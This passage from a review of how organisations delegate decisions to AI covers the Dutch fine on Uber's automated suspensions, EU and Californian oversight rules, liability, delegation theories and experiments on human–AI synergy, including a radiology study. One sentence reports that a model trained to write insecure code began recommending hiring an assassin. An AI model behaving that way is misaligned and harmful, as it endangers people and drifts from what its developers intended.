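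Uber has appealed (Hunton, *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers*, 2026) and disputes both the findings and the amount. The company told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent removals. It also said that few drivers were affected, with 126 in Europe losing their accounts over low ratings in 2021. In a statement quoted in Associated Press' *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (2026), it described the policies as "historic" and pointed to human reviews and a right of appeal for drivers. Paganini notes that it matters whether those protections existed at the time or came later. The fine may yet be reduced or annulled. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis, which found that courts had annulled, or companies were contesting, close to 40 percent of the €7.1 billion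 in GDPR fines announced until then.

None of the grounds for the fine concerns how often the software was wrong, and even a perfectly accurate system would have broken Article 22. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said that a person should have looked at these decisions first. Someone who wants each decision to go to whoever makes it better would instead start by asking how many of the drivers had committed fraud, and whether Uber's staff would have spotted them more reliably.

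Because the authority found no human involvement, its decision also doesn't show how much would have been enough. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had come closer to that question in April 2023, in a case brought by several drivers who had lost their Uber accounts over alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court concluded that the staff's part had been little more than symbolic.

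In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. PPC Land reports that the proposed text would allow a fully automated decision even where a person could have made it. Under that text, a company in Uber's position would have had a much better defence.

### Overseers, corroborators and directors

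Article 14 of the EU's AI Act regulates the design of AI systems, whereas the GDPR regulates individual decisions. It covers *high-risk* systems, which include those that companies use to select job applicants or assess borrowers. Developers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against automation bias, override or ignore the output, and stop the system. Companies that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July delayed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

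Article 14 therefore requires that people be able to step in. Nobody has to approve each case, so Cognizant's "human on the loop" arrangement could meet the requirement. The rules are stricter for systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, where two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

On 30 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which takes effect on 1 July 2027. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) explains that an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies "primarily" on the system, a person must corroborate the decision using the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If the person can't corroborate the output,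 or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person reviewed the result.

In California, a decision counts as human if a person has checked it against evidence. This standard is easier to meet than the Dutch guidance, because a manager may review the same data that the software used. The law also doesn't define "primarily". But once someone shows that an employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. That gives firms a reason to keep records of what their reviewers did. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, though public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages.

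Uber's drivers would gain little from a law like this if they worked as contractors. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) reports that a broader bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2025, would have covered independent contractors and decisions about hiring and promotion. Another new Californian law, AB 1979, applies the principle to medicine. Hospitals and clinics can't let AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

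Company law in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person. Directors can delegate a great deal to officers and committees, and the law protects them if they rely in good faith on reports from officers or from experts they chose with reasonable care. The wording refers to experts as people, so a board that relies on an AI forecast is better protected if an officer or adviser takes responsibility for it. English law is similar. After a single trader caused the collapse of Barings Bank in 1995, the High Court held that directors may delegate tasks and trust the people who carry them out, but still have a duty to supervise them.

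A board can therefore let software approve invoices, just as it can let a clerk do so, but it can't hand over decisions that belong to the board, such as whether to recommend a merger. For these, the directors must inform themselves and use their own judgement, though they needn't redo the calculations. A board can also keep formal authority over a decision while giving software a veto. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced that it had given an algorithm called VITAL a seat on its board. The algorithm couldn't legally be a director, but the human directors agreed not to invest in a company unless VITAL's analysis supported it.

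### When the overseer can't oversee

All these rules assume that the person in charge can do what the law expects. Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that this assumption is mostly false. He cites experiments in which people fail to catch an algorithm's errors. He thinks such policies can do harm, because an agency that wants to use a flawed system can point to the human overseer as a safeguard instead of showing that the system is good enough. When something goes wrong, the official who was supposed to notice gets the blame, rather than the people who bought or built the system.

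In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people left in charge of automated systems take the blame for failures over which they had little control, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. She compares them to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot switched itself off when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the crew suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions for which automation had left them badly prepared. Public accounts of the crash concentrated on the pilots' mistakes.

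A fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona, shows how blame can be divided between the person overseeing a machine and their employer. In March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, could have braked, but she had been looking at her phone. Uber had given her the job of watching a machine that nearly always worked. Federal investigators faulted her inattention, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its safety drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

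The clerk who signs three hundred recommendations a day is in a similar position. If the AI system pays a fraudulent invoice, she will have signed the approval.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and let the public review the justification. Without that evidence, the agency shouldn't use the algorithm for that decision. He doesn't conclude that AI should decide alone, and people who want to keep the final decision human can accept most of his proposal. It gives them a reason to prefer human-only decisions in some areas to hybrid ones in which the person has no real influence.

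### Liability and the right to contest

The most direct answer to Elish is to make the organisation that uses the system pay for any harm, regardless of who signed off on the decision. Courts already reason this way in simple cases. When an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and ordered it to compensate him.

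Liability can also give a firm a reason to make its reviews effective. Suppose a platform's software suspends 1,000 drivers, 10 of them wrongly, and each wrongful suspension costs the driver €5,000. Reviewing a case costs the platform €20, and reviewers catch 6 of the 10 mistakes. Reviewing every case is worthwhile overall, because it costs €20,000 and prevents €30,000 of harm. But if only one wronged driver in ten obtains compensation, reviewing saves the platform just €3,000 in compensation. The platform has a financial reason to review only if at least two thirds of wronged drivers would be paid.

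For this reason liability depends on the duty to inform people and on their right to contest. Drivers who don't know that software suspended them are unlikely to claim. Contesting can also be a cheap way to find mistakes. If 100 of the 1,000 drivers object, including 8 of the 10 whom the software wrongly suspended, the platform can review those 100 cases for €2,000 and, at the same success rate, correct about five of the mistakes. A full review would catch only slightly more and cost ten times as much. But drivers who object lose income until someone looks at their case, which is why Verdier's demand that a person look first goes further than a right of appeal.

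Compensation is slow. The French drivers complained in 2020, and any fine goes to the state, not to them. Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group that helped the drivers, is now preparing a class action to seek compensation. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, will treat software as a product and let injured people claim from its maker without proving fault. The rules cover physical and psychological injury, damaged property and lost data, so they wouldn't help a driver who had only lost earnings.

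### An agent that nobody can hold liable

For many disputes, it makes little difference that nobody can sue an AI system. If a manufacturer's clerk wrongly refuses to pay a supplier, the supplier sues the manufacturer, and it would do the same if software had refused. Economists have also modelled agents who have too little money to pay for the damage they cause. These agents still care about their wages and keeping their jobs, so the firm can use both to influence them. If an AI system cares about neither, the firm can deter only the system's developers, the managers who installed it and whoever reviews its work.

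Some legal rules also depend on what the decision-maker knew. In *Quoine v B2C2*, two programs had traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. Whether the trades were binding depended partly on whether the party that gained knew of the other side's mistake. Programs don't know anything in the legal sense, so in 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal looked instead at what the programmer had known and expected. That was manageable because the program always did the same thing in the same circumstances. It would be harder with an AI agent that works out its own way of carrying out a task.

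The models of Holmström, Aghion and Tirole, and Athey and colleagues have only two sides, the principal and those who decide or investigate for it. None includes a driver or supplier who can demand reasons or compensation, so a system that wrongly suspends drivers whenever this saves the firm money counts as perfectly congruent with the firm's interests. An economist can partly fix this by adding compensation to the firm's costs, but blame is harder to add because the firm can influence who is blamed.

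If every driver in the earlier example of 10 wrongful suspensions is compensated in full, the platform owes €50,000. It could spend €20,000 on reviewers to sign every suspension. If it can then avoid half the bill by blaming them, it saves €25,000 and comes out ahead even if they never correct a mistake. If the law makes the platform pay regardless of who signed, the reviewers are worth their cost only if they correct more than 4 of the 10. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a firm keeps formal authority for the sake of better choices. Here the platform leaves formal authority with people who can take the blame, and the legal rule on who pays determines whether it has any reason to give them real authority as well.

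## The view that a new theory is needed

Some researchers conclude that organisations need a new theory for AI, because theories built for tools and theories built for employees both give wrong predictions about it. A firm can promise a clerk a promotion, discipline her, or blame her when a payment goes wrong. None of this works on an AI system, because it has no wage, career or legal liability. But an AI agent also makes choices that a simple tool doesn't. A calculator only does the sum the clerk enters, while an AI agent told to "clear this mismatch" chooses whom to write to, what to offer and when to stop.

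Someone who treats the system as a tool will expect the clerk to make the same decisions faster, and will overlook the choices the system makes before she sees the case. Someone who treats the system as an employee will expect it to work harder for a bonus, or take more care if the firm threatens to replace it.

The line between a tool and a decision-maker is hard to draw. Konsynski, Kathuria and Karhade (2024), in *Cognitive Reapportionment and the Art of Letting Go*, note that a sieve sorts particles by size without reasoning about them. They compare the sieve to an algorithm that acts on the value of a single data item, where the person who set up the algorithm did the reasoning. An AI agent that plans its own steps clearly does more than a sieve, but a firm can't tell from that alone which parts of the older theory to give up.

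### Proposals from management research

Raisch and Krakowski (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Management*, started from three popular business books that advise companies to augment their staff rather than automate their work. Augmentation here means that people and machines work closely together on a task, whether or not they do better than a person alone. According to the books, a firm should choose between the two for each task, automating routine work, such as processing invoices, and using augmentation for anything more complex.

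Raisch and Krakowski argue that this advice holds only for a single task at a single moment. Over time, augmentation can lead to automation. At JP Morgan Chase, for example, experienced HR managers worked closely with an AI system for a year to find out what predicts good performance at the bank. They removed predictors that were biased or socially unacceptable, and their work enabled the bank to automate the assessment of candidates and do it without them. Raisch and Krakowski call the relationship a paradox because automation and augmentation conflict but also depend on each other. They warn that a firm that overemphasises either enters a self-reinforcing cycle that harms both the firm and society.

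This means that the answer to who should decide can change over time. Athey and colleagues compare two arrangements for a clerk and a system of given reliability, but at the bank, the first arrangement produced the system that made the second possible. Raisch and Krakowski also note that after such close collaboration, it can be impossible to separate people's contributions to a model from the machine's. A rejected candidate who asks who chose the criteria may therefore get no clear answer.

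Murray, Rhymer and Sirmon (2021), in *Humans and Technology*, examine organisational routines, the procedures that a firm repeats. Newer technologies can develop the procedure, choose the action in a particular case, or do both. Together with the case where technology does neither, this gives four forms of *conjoined agency*, their term for people and technology acting together.

| Form | Who develops the procedure | Who chooses the action | Invoice example |
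|---|---|---|---|
| Assisting | People | People | The clerk follows the firm's rules and uses software to find the contract |
| Arresting | People | Technology | Managers set a price limit, and software blocks any payment above it |
| Augmenting | Technology | People | Software learns which surcharges are worth disputing, and the clerk decides |
| Automating | Technology | Technology | Software learns which surcharges are worth disputing, and disputes them |

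In both the second and fourth forms, the AI alone decides each individual case, but managers have far more control in the second because they wrote the rule. An outsider who asks only who approved the payment would miss this difference.

Baird and Maruping (2021), in *The Next Generation of Research on IS Use*, add that a person can delegate a task to an information system and the system can delegate one to a person, as when software passes an unusual invoice to a clerk. In their framework, each side has its own abilities, preferences and role. To delegate, one side has to appraise the other, divide rights and responsibilities, and coordinate the work. Most delegation theory begins with a human principal who owns the decision, but in this framework the software may determine which decisions the person gets to make.

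Konsynski and colleagues divide a decision into elements and assign each according to the kind of reasoning it needs. *Deduction* draws a certain conclusion from known facts. For example, if the contract price is €10,000 and the bill is for €10,800, the bill is €800 higher. *Induction* finds patterns in data, for example that suppliers usually drop a surcharge when a customer objects. *Abduction* looks for a plausible explanation, for example that this supplier billed more because it is short of cash. They would give deduction, and to some extent induction, to machines and leave abduction to people. They also argue that organisations hand over control only once their trust in the system has passed a threshold.

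### Why new labels may not be enough

Hadfield and Koh admit that it is tempting for economists to take a standard model of delegation and replace the agent with an AI. Developers train AI systems to achieve objectives, and economists also describe people as pursuing objectives. In some experiments, language models have chosen as consistently as textbook agents, and in others they have shown human biases.

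They resist the conclusion for several reasons. The evidence is limited and partly contradictory, and findings about one generation of models may not hold for the next. Small differences between people and AI can grow when many AI agents interact. Most importantly, the developer can't fully specify what the system should aim for, so even if the system optimises something, nobody can be sure what. For example, one model that researchers trained to write insecure code also began to recommend hiring an assassin to deal with a troublesome spouse.

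A firm has the same trouble specifying what it wants when it tells a human clerk to "approve reasonable surcharges". But people use shared norms to fill the gaps in their instructions, and a continuing relationship gives them a reason to do so sensibly. Economists call this a *relational contract*, an informal understanding that both sides keep because they value future dealings with each other. The clerk doesn't pay an absurd surcharge partly because she wants to keep her job and the buyer's respect. Hadfield and Koh ask how developers could build AI agents that understand such norms, and what could keep those agents to an agreement in place of money and future dealings. Applying a model of the clerk to an AI agent unchanged would mean assuming that both already exist.

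The differences that people cite in support of a new theory come down to five alleged gaps in the existing one:

1. An AI system has no private cost of effort, unlike the clerk. Computing costs money, but the firm pays for it and sees the bill.
2. It has no liability. A court can't fine a system that owns nothing. Hadfield and Koh discuss two remedies, which are to register every AI agent to a person or company that answers for it, or to make AI agents legal persons with assets that a court could seize.
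3. Its errors come in copies, because many firms run the same model.
4. The developer sets part of its behaviour. Training, filters and hidden instructions shape what the system does before the firm gives its first order, so another company has already told the firm's agent how to behave.
5. Its ability changes after the firm has delegated. In the worked example of the Athey–Bryan–Gans model, the AI system should decide if it finds the answer more than two thirds of the time. An update that raises its reliability from 60 to 70 percent should therefore move the final decision from the clerk to the system overnight, and a bad update should move it back.

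### Chains of delegation

An AI agent can also delegate to other AI agents. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind argue that current systems mostly split a task into parts and pass them on by simple rules. In their view, proper delegation also transfers authority, settles who is responsible for the result, sets clear limits and gives each side grounds for trusting the other.

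How much freedom an agent should have depends partly on two properties of the task. *Verifiability* is how easily someone can check the result. A program can check a mathematical proof, so it hardly matters who wrote it. Open-ended research, however, needs either a trusted agent or expensive oversight. *Reversibility* is how far someone can undo the effects. An AI agent can draft an email with few controls but needs stricter ones to send it.

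The cost of checking work can make a person cheaper than an AI system, even when the system itself costs almost nothing to use. Suppose an AI agent drafts a contract for €5 and a lawyer charges €400. For a standard order, the firm might spend €20 checking the AI agent's draft, so the AI agent is far cheaper. For a €20 million deal, it might spend €600 checking the AI agent's draft and €100 checking the lawyer's. The total is then €605 with the AI agent and €500 with the lawyer.

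A person's main concern can also get lost in a long chain of delegation. Management theorists use the term *zone of indifference* for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without questioning them. Tomašev and colleagues argue that in current AI systems this zone covers almost everything that doesn't trigger a safety rule. Suppose the finance director tells an AI agent to settle the €800 dispute without upsetting the supplier. That agent tells a second agent to settle the dispute cheaply, and the second tells a third to refuse any surcharge that lacks a receipt. The third agent refuses, and the supplier holds back the next delivery. Each instruction was acceptable in itself, but the first agent didn't pass on the director's concern about upsetting the supplier.

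If each handover independently has a 95 percent chance of preserving the original intention, the intention has an 86 percent chance of surviving three handovers and only a 60 percent chance of surviving ten. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognise when an acceptable request is still ambiguous, and then to challenge it or ask a person. But if the agents ask about every ambiguity, the clerk again faces three hundred queries a day, so the firm also needs to know how many agents one person can oversee reliably.

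Much of the framework comes from existing theory. Tomašev and colleagues draw on the principal–agent problem, on research into how many subordinates a manager can supervise, and on *transaction cost economics*, which explains why firms exist by comparing the cost of organising work internally with the cost of buying it in. Their contribution is to combine these ideas for networks in which either side of a handover may be a person or an AI system.

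### Competence and coordination

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) models whole firms and distinguishes two kinds of ability. *Competence* is how well people or AI systems do the work itself, such as coding or writing. *Coordination* is how well they work together, and it determines how output per worker changes as the firm grows. A firm's size, m, is the number of people it employs plus the number of AI copies it runs.

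In their main illustration, output per worker, human or AI, is

L × e^(φm/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(y* − 1)

where L is competence, φ is the strength of the gains from dividing up the work, and y* is the average coordination of everyone in the firm. As the firm grows, the second factor rises quickly and then levels off. If y* is below 1, the third factor falls, because everyone has more colleagues to keep track of. The firm reaches its best size when the proportional gain from growing a little more, φ/(1 + m)², equals the proportional loss, (1 − y*)/(1 + m). Solving for m gives

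m* = φ/(1 − y*) − 1

Imas and colleagues set φ at 1.75 and the coordination of ordinary workers at 0.75, which gives a best size of 6.

| Coordination y* | Best firm size m* |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 |
| 0.95 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

At exactly 1, output per worker keeps rising with size but levels off. Above 1, it rises without bound, and Imas and colleagues call such AI "supercooperative".

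Competence doesn't appear in the formula for the best size. An AI system that becomes twice as good at every task doubles the output of an AI-only firm of any size but gives the firm no reason to grow. In a mixed firm, greater competence can change the size indirectly, if the firm replaces people with AI copies that coordinate better or worse than those people did.

The model also explains how a team of people can outproduce an AI system that matches the average person. Suppose a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer the reverse. A firm needs both skills and is limited by its weaker one, so its competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores. This is 1.8 for a firm of only coders or only writers, but 5 for an equal mix. Three coders and three writers produce 13.8 units per person. By the same formula, an AI system with the competence and coordination of the average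 person working alone produces about 5 units per copy, even at its best firm size. Adding copies doesn't make up for the system's weak points, because every copy has the same ones.

A third kind of worker scores only 1 at both tasks but 0.97 at coordination. Any test of individual skill would rank her last, but in the model she earns almost ten times what she could elsewhere because she makes everyone around her more productive. If AI then becomes better than every person at both tasks but no better at coordination, these coordinators work with AI copies and earn more than the specialists. This is an argument against deciding who keeps a job by comparing people with AI one task at a time.

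### AI-only firms

AI can replace people in this model in two ways. In one example, AI coordinates almost as well as the best people, and its score at both tasks rises from 3 to 3.4. A firm that employs both people and AI gradually cuts the number of specialists, and it uses only AI once the score reaches about 3.3.

In another example, the AI system's score at both tasks stays at 4 while its coordination improves. Running a copy costs as much as a specialist could earn elsewhere. At a coordination of 0.80, an AI-only firm produces about 12.2 units per copy, while human teams produce 13.8 units per person. At 0.85, the AI-only firm produces 13.7. When coordination rises slightly above 0.85, AI-only firms can undercut the human ones, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once.

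In the second example, nobody decides to delegate a person's work to AI. The manufacturer's clerk could keep all her authority until a competitor without clerks took the manufacturer's customers. The other theories of delegation concern a single organisation's choice, so they would not cover this change.

Once AI coordination exceeds 1, a single giant AI-only firm supplies almost all of a sufficiently large market. Small markets have too few buyers for size to bring such an advantage, so specialists can still find work there. Some human coordinators lose their jobs because AI copies no longer need a person to coordinate them. If coordination improves further, even the giant firm shrinks, because it needs fewer copies to supply every buyer.

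Imas and colleagues stress that these scenarios are "not empirical forecasts". They call the formula in the illustration a little "ad hoc", although their general model relies on broader assumptions. They also expect regulation, competition between AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts to prevent a runaway firm in practice. The model doesn't specify a hierarchy inside the firm, so a manager can't use it to decide whether the clerk or the AI system should approve an invoice.

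Current AI seems to be well below the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite Toby Ord's estimates that doubling the number of AI agents raises output by about 40 to 60 percent, which corresponds to a coordination value of 0.48 to 0.68 in their formula. They add that the estimates probably understate the value of AI teams, because a team can also finish sooner.

### Which proposals could turn out to be wrong

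A sceptic can reply that several of these proposals are classifications. The four forms of conjoined agency help a manager describe what a firm does, but evidence from the firm could not prove the categories false. To test the theory, researchers would need a claim about results, for example that routines change faster when technology develops the procedure. The same applies to Baird and Maruping's framework and to newer work from industry. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) sorts AI agents by whether someone holds a mandate over them, meaning an authorisation that person can revoke. Ferreira, who works for Wyrde AI, states that the paper reports no empirical results, though it proposes scenarios for testing systems.

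The sceptic can also answer the five gaps one by one. Athey and colleagues already set the AI system's cost of effort to zero. Economists have models of agents who can't pay for the damage they cause, and of judges who make some of the same errors. Since the 1980s they have studied *common agency*, in which one agent serves several principals, and the developer can be one of them. If the system's ability changes, the firm can put the new reliability into the same formula.

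Hadfield and Koh themselves cite economists who have extended standard models to cover AI. In a model by Annie Liang, AI "clones" search an unlimited population for someone's best match. When many characteristics matter, small errors in how the clones represent people make the results so poor that meeting just two people in person works better. As early as 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied programs that can read each other's code. Suppose two firms each do better if both compromise, but each is tempted to exploit the other. If both use a program that compromises only with an exact copy of itself, they both compromise, and neither gains by switching to another program. Ordinary game theory can describe such programs, even though people can't let others inspect their intentions in this way.

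The argument for a new theory is stronger when the gaps occur together. A single update can change a system's abilities and preferences in thousands of firms on the same day, without any of those firms having chosen it. A model that deals with one gap at a time would miss this. But to show that a new theory is necessary, its supporters would need an example that a standard model gets wrong even after economists have adjusted it for all five gaps, and none of these proposals provides one.

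Raisch and Krakowski word their claim cautiously, but it can be tested. If augmentation prepares the way for automation, tasks that people and AI share should become AI-only more often than similar tasks that people do alone. *Competing With Smart Machines* (2025) belongs to a line of work by researchers who consider partial automation more likely than mass unemployment. If most shared tasks stayed shared for many years, the bank's experience would look like an exception. *Navigating the Automation–Augmentation Paradox* (2025) applies the idea to public management, but a case study can't show how often shared tasks become AI-only. The warning against putting too much emphasis on either automation or augmentation is harder to test, because any firm that fails will seem to confirm it unless someone defines "too much" in advance.

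The claim by Konsynski and colleagues that people are better at abduction is easy to test by giving people and AI systems the same puzzling cases and checking whose explanations turn out to be right. Their trust threshold can be tested only if someone measures trust separately from delegation. If delegating is the only sign that a firm has passed the threshold, the theory fits whatever the firm does. Tomašev and colleagues' point about verification costs would be wrong if firms found AI cheaper even for work that is expensive to check. But that prediction comes from transaction cost economics, so it doesn't show that AI needs a new theory.

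Imas and colleagues predict that AI-only firms will grow larger if AI systems get better at coordinating, but not if they only become more competent. Inferring coordination from firm size would be circular, so they propose measuring it directly by testing how output grows with the number of identical AI copies when each has the same computing power. Their model extends the standard model of automation, in which firms assign each task to people or machines, and gives the same output and wages when size brings neither gains nor losses.

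The early data can't settle the matter. Imas and colleagues cite a finding that startups built around AI employ 25 percent fewer people than comparable startups, and consider it consistent with their model, in which more competent but poorly coordinated AI leads to smaller firms. But firm size in the model includes AI copies as well as employees. By that measure, a startup with 15 employees and 200 AI agents is much larger than one with 20 employees and no AI, even though it employs fewer people.

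## Whether people and AI together decide better than the better of the two

If the manufacturer's clerks make fewer mistakes with an AI system than without it, the result is augmentation. It is synergy if the clerks and the system together also make fewer mistakes than the system alone. If they make more, the firm is paying for work that lowers accuracy. To tell which is the case, the firm has to test the clerks alone, the system alone and the two together on the same invoices.

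The comparison with AI alone matters less where the law requires a person to be involved in the decision. The firm then only needs to know whether that person decides better with AI than without it.

### Experiments up to 2023

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed 370 effect sizes from these experiments as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If clerks typically differ by 10 correct invoices in 100, a g of −0.23 means about two fewer correct invoices per 100.

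Combinations of people and AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of people alone and AI alone (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 lower).

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better party alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing from a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| Creating content | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
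| People better than AI | +0.46 |

One research team used the same experimental design for several tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, AI alone 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. When it was to classify pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, AI alone 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

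It is hard for a weaker judge to improve on the system's decisions. A hotel review is either fake or genuine, so overruling the system corrects an error when it is wrong and creates one when it is right. The combination therefore beats the system only if more than half of the overrides are correct. This system is wrong 27 percent of the time, so someone who overruled it at random would be correct 27 percent of the time, and she would have to be correct nearly twice as often to improve on it. If the system were right 95 percent of the time, her overrides would have to be correct ten times as often as random ones.

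In more than 95 percent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The average therefore mostly reflects that arrangement and provides little evidence about voting, averaging or selective automation. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average was +0.22, but with so few results it could easily be due to chance.

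These figures describe an earlier generation of AI, and few of the experiments involved generative AI. Researchers also chose the tasks, which may not resemble the work that firms do. Results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide for any particular firm. Most experiments counted every mistake equally, so they would undervalue a person who makes many small errors but prevents a rare disaster. The benchmark is also demanding, because the researchers could see afterwards whether people or AI did better, while a firm has to choose beforehand. A firm that wrongly left the bird pictures to AI would get 73 percent right, compared with 90 percent if it had combined people and AI.

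### Experiments with generative AI

The same team has since built a self-updating review that covers only generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report results up to 26 October 2026 from 451 experiments in 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. Only 54 of the experiments also tested AI alone, and in those the combinations scored 0.35 below the better of the two. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the loss to 0.20. In 2024 the team had considered generative AI a promising place to look for synergy, but on average these experiments didn't find it either.

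The 2024 review found that where people were better than AI, combining the two brought a clear gain over people alone, which counts as synergy because people were the better of the two. That finding now looks weaker. In the new review, combinations beat people by a wide margin only where AI was the stronger party. Firms therefore have less reason than in 2024 to assume that adding AI will improve work their staff already do better than the software.

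Dividing the work looks more promising. Experiments in which people and AI handled different parts of a task showed more synergy than other experiments. However, Vaccaro and colleagues compared many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons, so this difference could be due to chance. The experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers by hand at each stage, and an AI model from another company agreed with 83 percent of the inclusion decisions made after a full reading. The review includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so many of them probably used weaker models than firms can buy now. It doesn't separate the results by model generation. For decisions with a right answer, the arithmetic of overrides and the untested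 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol from the fact-checking experiment both suggest that synergy will be harder to achieve with stronger models.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a reply to the 2024 review, argues that researchers underestimate the potential for synergy because they neglect how people learn. For example, a clerk who finds out each month which of her overrides were right might get better at judging when to override the AI. That possibility is a reason to run longer experiments, but it isn't yet evidence that people would learn enough to produce synergy.

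### The radiology experiment

Averages over many experiments don't explain why combinations fall short. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in how experts use predictions. They asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability of several conditions and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

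The AI system was CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019 trained on about 224,000 X-rays. It uses only the image. At each assessment, a radiologist saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history (the doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or with both. Some radiologists assessed the same patients in all four ways, at least two weeks apart, so the researchers could compare the same radiologist's assessments of the same patient with and without AI.

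Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists. They asked the radiologists how likely each condition was and counted it as present if the average probability was above 50 percent.

The AI system was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, their estimates moved about 18 percent closer to the system's, but on average they became no more accurate and took about 4 percent longer. But the clinical history reduced their average error by 4 percent. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the system lacked, which is one of the conditions that Choudhary and colleagues set for a successful combination.

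The average combines gains and losses that cancel out. The AI system's predictions helped when it was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and misled those who had been confident that nothing was wrong. Of the radiologists, 48 percent improved with AI.

Extra information can't harm someone who uses it correctly, because she can always ignore it. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists made two mistakes. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own view, which the researchers call *automation neglect*. They also treated the prediction as independent evidence, although they and the system had looked at the same X-ray. This is *signal dependence neglect*, a broader form of the correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues describe.

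The researchers measured both mistakes with a formula for the odds, meaning the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log(odds after seeing the AI's prediction) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the prediction) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

The *likelihood ratio* is the number by which the prediction should multiply the odds. Someone who reasons perfectly has b = d = 1 and uses a ratio that accounts for what she has already seen. The version that best fitted the radiologists had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, and its ratio ignored the overlap between the prediction and what they had already seen.

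If the radiologists had only given the AI too little weight, they would have moved in the right direction but not far enough, which would not have made them worse. Ignoring the overlap can move them in the wrong direction.

### An example of overlapping evidence

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a lung condition. A radiologist finds 200 of the X-rays faintly suspicious, and 60 of those patients have the condition, so she estimates a 30 percent chance for each of the 200. The AI system gives 200 patients a probability of 20 percent, and 40 of them have the condition, so it is calibrated. Both react to the same faint shadows, and 120 patients are in both groups. Of these 120, 30 (25 percent) have the condition.

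Among patients whose X-rays she finds suspicious, half of the sick ones and 64 percent of the healthy ones get a score of 20 percent from the AI. That score should therefore lower her estimate slightly, from 30 to 25 percent.

If she ignores the overlap, she compares the AI's 20 percent with the 10 percent of all patients who have the condition. These are odds of 1 to 4 and 1 to 9, so the score seems to multiply the odds by 2.25. Her own odds then rise from 3 to 7 (about 0.43 to 1) to about 0.96 to 1, a probability of 49 percent.

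Suppose also that missing the condition is twice as bad as an unnecessary follow-up, which is roughly how the radiologists in the experiment weighed the two. She should then recommend a follow-up if the probability is above one third. In the last column, an unnecessary follow-up counts as 1 and a missed case as 2.

| How she forms her estimate | Estimate | Recommendation | Cost for the 120 patients |
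|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 30% | No follow-up | 60 |
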